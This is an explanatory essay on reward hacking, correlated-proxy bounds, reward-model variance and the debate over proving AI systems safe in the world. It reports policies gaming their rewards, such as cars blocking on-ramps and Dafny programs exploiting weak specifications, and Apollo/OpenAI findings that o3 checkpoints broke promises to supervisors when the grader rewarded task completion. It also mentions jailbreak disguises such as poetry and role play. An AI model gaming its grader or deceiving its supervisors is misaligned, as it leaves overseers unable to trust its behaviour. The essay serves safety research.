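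On finite sets of policies, unhackable rewards work by giving equal scores to some policies that the true reward ranks differently. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning the attic alone ties with cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. The theorem guarantees only that an unhackable reward of this kind exists, not that a learned reward model will be one.

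A developer can also restrict the set to the policies being considered for deployment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward and the true reward are not hackable on a set of two policies, the reference and the optimum of the repaired reward. The result covers only that comparison and excludes the intermediate policies produced during training. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

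### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the reward model's score has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the responses of a base policy. This formalises what developers usually know, that the score tracks the true reward on ordinary behaviour. A trained policy is then reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

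Their guarantee has a short derivation. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results m (model) and t (true). Then

m = ρ · t + √(1 − ρ²) · e

where e is the part of the score that has no correlation with the true reward. Under a new policy π, the average of e can't exceed √χ², where χ² is the average of π(y)/π_base(y) over π's own responses, minus 1. Any further gain in score must come from t, so

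average of t ≥ (average of m − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

If the right side is above zero, the true reward has improved. The theorem requires that π never produces an output the base policy couldn't produce.

In the three-response case, suppose the base policy writes each response equally often, which makes ρ about 0.82. If training changes the probabilities to 50%, 20% and 30%, the score rises by 0.18 and the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.15 (the actual rise is 0.2). If training instead moves all of the second response's probability to the third, the bound falls to −0.40 and no longer guarantees an improvement. With the earlier reference policy, which almost never writes the best response, the correlation is about −1, so the score doesn't qualify as a proxy.

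The bound is hard to use for long texts. If training makes a typical response 130 times as likely, χ² is about 129. Even with a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the average score would have to rise by five standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The developer also has to estimate ρ from people's judgements, so the result is a statistical guarantee, not a proof about the network.

The theorem suggests penalising √χ² instead of the KL divergence. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the factor by which a response has become more likely (about 14 for a factor of a million), while χ² grows with the factor itself. For tasks with several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often two policies reach each situation, as well as how they act in it. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the actions but pushed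 glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

They tested both ideas on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The KL penalty applies to actions and the χ² penalty applies to the states and actions reached, but this distinction disappears for a chatbot writing single responses.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
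| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, where the score was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could go faster. The χ² penalty did best in all five rows, though its lead on the chatbot task is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. They also estimated χ² with another neural network, so the experiments support the method but don't certify the policies.

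### Observed reward hacking

The reward model's accuracy can fall sharply as training proceeds. In Ono and colleagues' runs with standard training on the summarisation task and a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the true reward, again as a stronger model judged it, peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. Leading reward models can also score gibberish above meaningful reference answers, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, so the problem extends beyond plausible but flawed answers.

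Replacing the learned reward model with a program verifier removes errors in the scoring but not errors in the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes Dafny training in which a separate check withheld reward from programs that altered the specification or turned off verification. A verified program earned 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

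Some of that gain came from weak specifications. One task, "Cowbell Packing", required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm, but its specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the program called that function. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier was right to accept them. The thesis examined only five tasks this way, so it doesn't establish how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

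A language model then rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark, and the 1,149 without unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications were kept. In a new run on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filtered tasks were also harder, so the lower rewards don't directly measure the earlier gaming. Weak properties of a reward model carry the same risk of gaming, as with the earlier score r = 1 − v, which ignored helpfulness.

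### Accurate models that teach slowly

A reward model can avoid all of these errors and still be of little use in training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

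(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate reward model can still produce a low reward variance. Take the true rewards (2, 1, 0) again, with the reference policy that writes the second response 80% of the time and the third 20%. A model that scores the responses (2, 0.01, 0) ranks them perfectly and uses the same range. But its scores for the second and third responses are almost equal, so the variance is about 0.00002, compared with 0.16 for the true rewards. The lower limit on training time is therefore about 20 times as high.

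Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the true reward and putting all scores on the same scale. They made one perfectly accurate model by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order, which reduced the variance to 0.11. Training on this model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on a learned model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, so accuracy still matters.

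The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses may give nearly equal scores to another's, so Razin and colleagues argue against ranking reward models without considering the policy they will train.

This creates a tension with some of the properties that verifiers can prove. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses, so a model with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

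reward variance ≤ L² · (half the average squared distance between two responses' embeddings)

If the policy's responses have similar embeddings and L is small, training will be slow. Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance but also raises L tenfold.

### Properties that constrain the policy most

For two responses to the same prompt, the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y) / π(y′) = (π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) · e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

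A proved property therefore constrains the optimal policy only as far as it limits the difference between the scores of a violation y and a safe response y′. The table shows the most that training can multiply the odds of y against y′ under each kind of property, with β = 0.1.

| Proved property | Largest factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and B | e^(B/β) | 490 million for B = 2 |
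| Lipschitz constant L, responses a distance d apart | e^(Ld/β) | 24 for L = √10, d = 0.1 |
| Monotone in severity, responses otherwise identical | 1 | 1 |
| Safe responses score at least m higher | e^(−m/β) | 0.000045 for m = 1 |

Of the four properties, only the ranking with a margin forces training to make violations rarer. Monotonicity stops training from favouring the worse of two otherwise identical responses, but such pairs are uncommon. The other two only limit the damage.

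The ranking doesn't have to hold for every safe response. Suppose a verifier proves that no violation scores above c, and the reference policy, for a given prompt, writes safe responses scoring at least c + m with probability q. If it writes violations with probability p, their share at the optimum is at most

(p/q) · e^(−m/β)

In the running example, c is 1.2. If 10% of the reference policy's responses are violations and half are safe responses scoring at least 1.9, the trained policy's share of violations falls below 0.02%. The developer needs a proof only for c and can estimate p and q by sampling. But if the best safe response to a prompt scores 0.8, m is negative and the bound gives no protection.

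One remedy is to guarantee a good safe option for every prompt, for instance by fixing the score of a standard refusal at 1.5. The refusal then scores at least 0.3 higher than every serious violation. But it also scores higher than some harmless answers, such as the one at (0.5, 0.1), so the policy may refuse many requests it should answer. If the reference policy writes the refusal 1% of the time and violations 10% of the time, the bound is 50% at β = 0.1, which is above the starting rate of 10%, and 2.5% at β = 0.05.

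These bounds describe the exact optimum, which training may not reach. They also require the proof to cover every violation, including those that only the trained policy would produce, and no current verifier can do that starting from the text itself.

### Policies that track the grader

The remaining premise, that training yields a policy that acts on the reward as intended, is about what the policy has learned. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI study reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it expects its grader to reward. The grader can be a reward model, a test suite or a monitor.

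To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents had to describe both parties, because a model that read only about the grader might conclude that everyone wanted the same thing. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

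| Checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a check on models trained to please a known party, the method correctly identified that party.

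The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and the experiments covered only coding tasks with an automated grader, so the figures don't carry over directly to chatbots trained on human preferences. The underlying difficulty is more general, though. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, a policy that follows the developer's intentions and one that follows the grader produce the same responses in training. Any reward model gives them the same scores, so no property of the reward model can determine whether training produces one or the other. The two may behave differently once the grader is absent, or once the policy has learned that the grader is absent.

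## The dispute over whether proofs can cover behaviour in the world

Any harm from a policy usually occurs after it answers, when a person follows its advice or runs its code. To prove anything about that harm, a verifier needs a mathematical description of what happens next. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a description accurate enough to make the proof useful.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

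*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for trying to prove that AI systems behave safely in the world. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three components, which the table illustrates for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

| Component | What it does | For the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | predicts the effects of the system's outputs | how readers act on advice and how their bodies respond |
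| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | the chance that a piece of advice injures its reader is below one in a million |
| Verifier | proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't | a proof or bound for every question in a stated set |

A verifier needs a world model to relate a system's inputs to outcomes in the world. Every proof about a reward model so far relates inputs only to outputs. The AI system itself can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

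Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theory of engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Bridges are a good argument for theory, but engineers don't prove that a bridge will stand. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that structural engineers use physical models to estimate tolerances, whereas proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI add a formal specification and hope for much stronger guarantees.

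Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in 2023 for designing systems to be provable from the start. Ordinary programs would replace neural networks wherever possible, and AI would write those programs or extract them from trained networks. People wouldn't have to understand the programs or their proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof. Sensors and processors would come with proofs too, since attackers have broken into verified software through the hardware it runs on. This plan doesn't suit reward models well, because developers train them when they can't write a program to do the same job.

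### A reward model as the safety specification

In this scheme, a learned reward model would most naturally supply the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything humans want, in every context). A formula such as r(x, y) ≥ 1.5 comes closest to level 4, which combines logic with neural networks that represent human concepts.

They allow a reward function as a specification only if it is bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and has no reason to keep optimising. A clipped score with a threshold meets this condition, but an instruction to maximise a score with no upper limit doesn't.

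A threshold creates a new problem because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix a zero point. Adding ten points to every score in the running example would let even the worst violations pass the test r ≥ 1.5. Dalrymple and colleagues say more generally that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can't identify a single reward function. They add that learned reward models are hard to interpret and depend heavily on assumptions about how people make choices. They conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can reliably supply specifications.

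A reward model also scores a response rather than its consequences. To specify outcomes, it would have to score the situations the world model predicts. Its developers would then need people's judgements about those situations, and a person comparing two pieces of medical advice may not know which would lead to the better outcome.

### Rules for the world

Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules that a proof would need.

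Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give complete rules for everything in ordinary human experience, leaving out only extremes such as black holes and the early universe. Engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some scientists are now writing such models in Lean. Omohundro also rejected the argument that verification must fail because no program can verify all software. Designers need to verify only the systems they build, and they can build them with verification in mind.

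The reply about design is strong, but the one about physics is weaker. Nobody can calculate a drug's effect on a patient from the equations of particle physics. Scientists instead use approximations fitted to experiments, and a proof based on an approximation is only as reliable as those experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect deriving world models from basic physics to involve "immense computational complexity".

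People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the verifier to check them all. This avoids having to predict anyone's choice, but it can make the specification impossible to satisfy. If the chatbot gives the correct dose of a medicine and the list includes taking that dose twice, the verifier can't prove the advice harmless. Removing that action from the list would make the proof possible, but someone would have to justify assuming that nobody takes the dose twice.

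### Missing data and physical harm

Dickson also objects that a prediction needs data about the starting state as well as rules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this. They note that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so researchers must estimate those facts from observations and allow for uncertainty.

They give a simple formula for this allowance. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a verifier proves the system safe for n steps according to that model, then the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least

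(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 1,000, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. A developer would usually have to estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with events, which assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise testing for relying on the same assumption.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on random inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that such guarantees are far beyond current science, and gives DNA synthesis as an example. By his account, Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to prove that each piece of DNA is safe for humans. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

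Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same proposal more narrowly, as machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. This version is much more realistic, because a program can compare each order with a fixed list of sequences. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. A proof about a reward model would have the same gap if it relied on a list of known harmful responses.

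Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers examined particular threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

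They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because causing harm takes much less knowledge than ruling it out. An attacker needs to know of only one bug to crash a server, but proving that a program will never crash anyone's server requires a model of every server it might contact, including bugs that nobody has found.

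### Cheaper proofs in 2026

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he thought this would make many safety applications possible. Proofs about software have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

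The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs are 180 million lines long according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). No person could read either amount, so confidence in the result depends on the program that checks the proofs and on the statements they prove.

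Security properties are well suited to this approach. A typical one is that no input can make a program read memory it shouldn't. This has the same precise meaning for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet, and it doesn't require a model of their users. Because the proofs concern compiled code, a faulty compiler can't make the program that runs differ from the one in the proof.

A reward model also depends on ordinary software, which developers could verify in the same way. For example, they could prove that the clipping step runs on every score, or that text written by the policy can never overwrite a stored score. Such proofs would help guard against bugs and tampering. But even if proofs become easier to write, developers would still need a definition of harm, and proofs about existing code wouldn't tighten the bounds on a transformer.

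Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about software in general. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

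AI can also help write specifications, but mistakes in them are harder to catch than mistakes in proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents and finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into logic usually follow the rules of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning. A verifier can then prove the wrong statement, which gives people false assurance.

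The same review highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safe outcome. This could happen, for instance, if an agent cancels a customer's old flight and a safety check then blocks the new booking, leaving the customer with no flight. A rule about single actions isn't enough to prevent this, so the specification has to cover the whole transaction.

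### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The theorem concerns a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. It assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. Under these assumptions, some true statement about the prompts that a policy forbids has no proof the checker will accept. The statement has this form:

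"Every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits."

The argument, slightly reordered, goes as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some forbidden prompt. A search program could then try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
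3. The search program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then output the prompt, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore never accepts such a proof.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". The theorem applies to this policy, because infinitely many prompts contain the word, yet a very short program can find and block them all.

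A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, but its proof has further gaps. The theorem is supposed to guarantee a true statement. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt, the statement is false for all of those prompts, yet Vassilev still counts the theorem as satisfied.

Size also matters in this version. A program can contain the prompt it outputs, so the statement can be true only if n is at most roughly the length of the longest prompt. But the search program has to contain the checker. A million-token prompt takes up about 4 megabytes, while a guardrail network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. If that network is the checker, the search program is far longer than n bits and the contradiction in step 4 disappears.

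NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails doesn't depend on the theorem. The many ways Vassilev describes to disguise a harmful request, such as poetry, role play and pictures made of text characters, are a good reason to follow that advice. For reward models, the theorem doesn't rule out proving any particular bound or ranking.

### What each side concedes

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it as one part of a varied approach to safety. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also warns that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers. Vassilev accepts that his theorem doesn't give attackers a way to find a successful prompt, and that updating a policy can make attacks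 harder.

Omohundro conceded that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they face big challenges, and that the transition to provably safe systems could involve great hardship and loss of life. He also narrowed his claim when a reader asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He answered that he aims to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, through software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. He agreed that an AI system hiding outside that infrastructure could be a huge problem.

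Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They see the best early opportunities in tasks with simple specifications, such as building machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials.

Some of the work on Guaranteed Safe AI has since moved in that direction. A newsletter that began by covering the field announced in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) that it would focus more directly on AI security. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, now covers both long-term research on AI-assisted formal methods and funding for teams that apply current methods to real-world problems.
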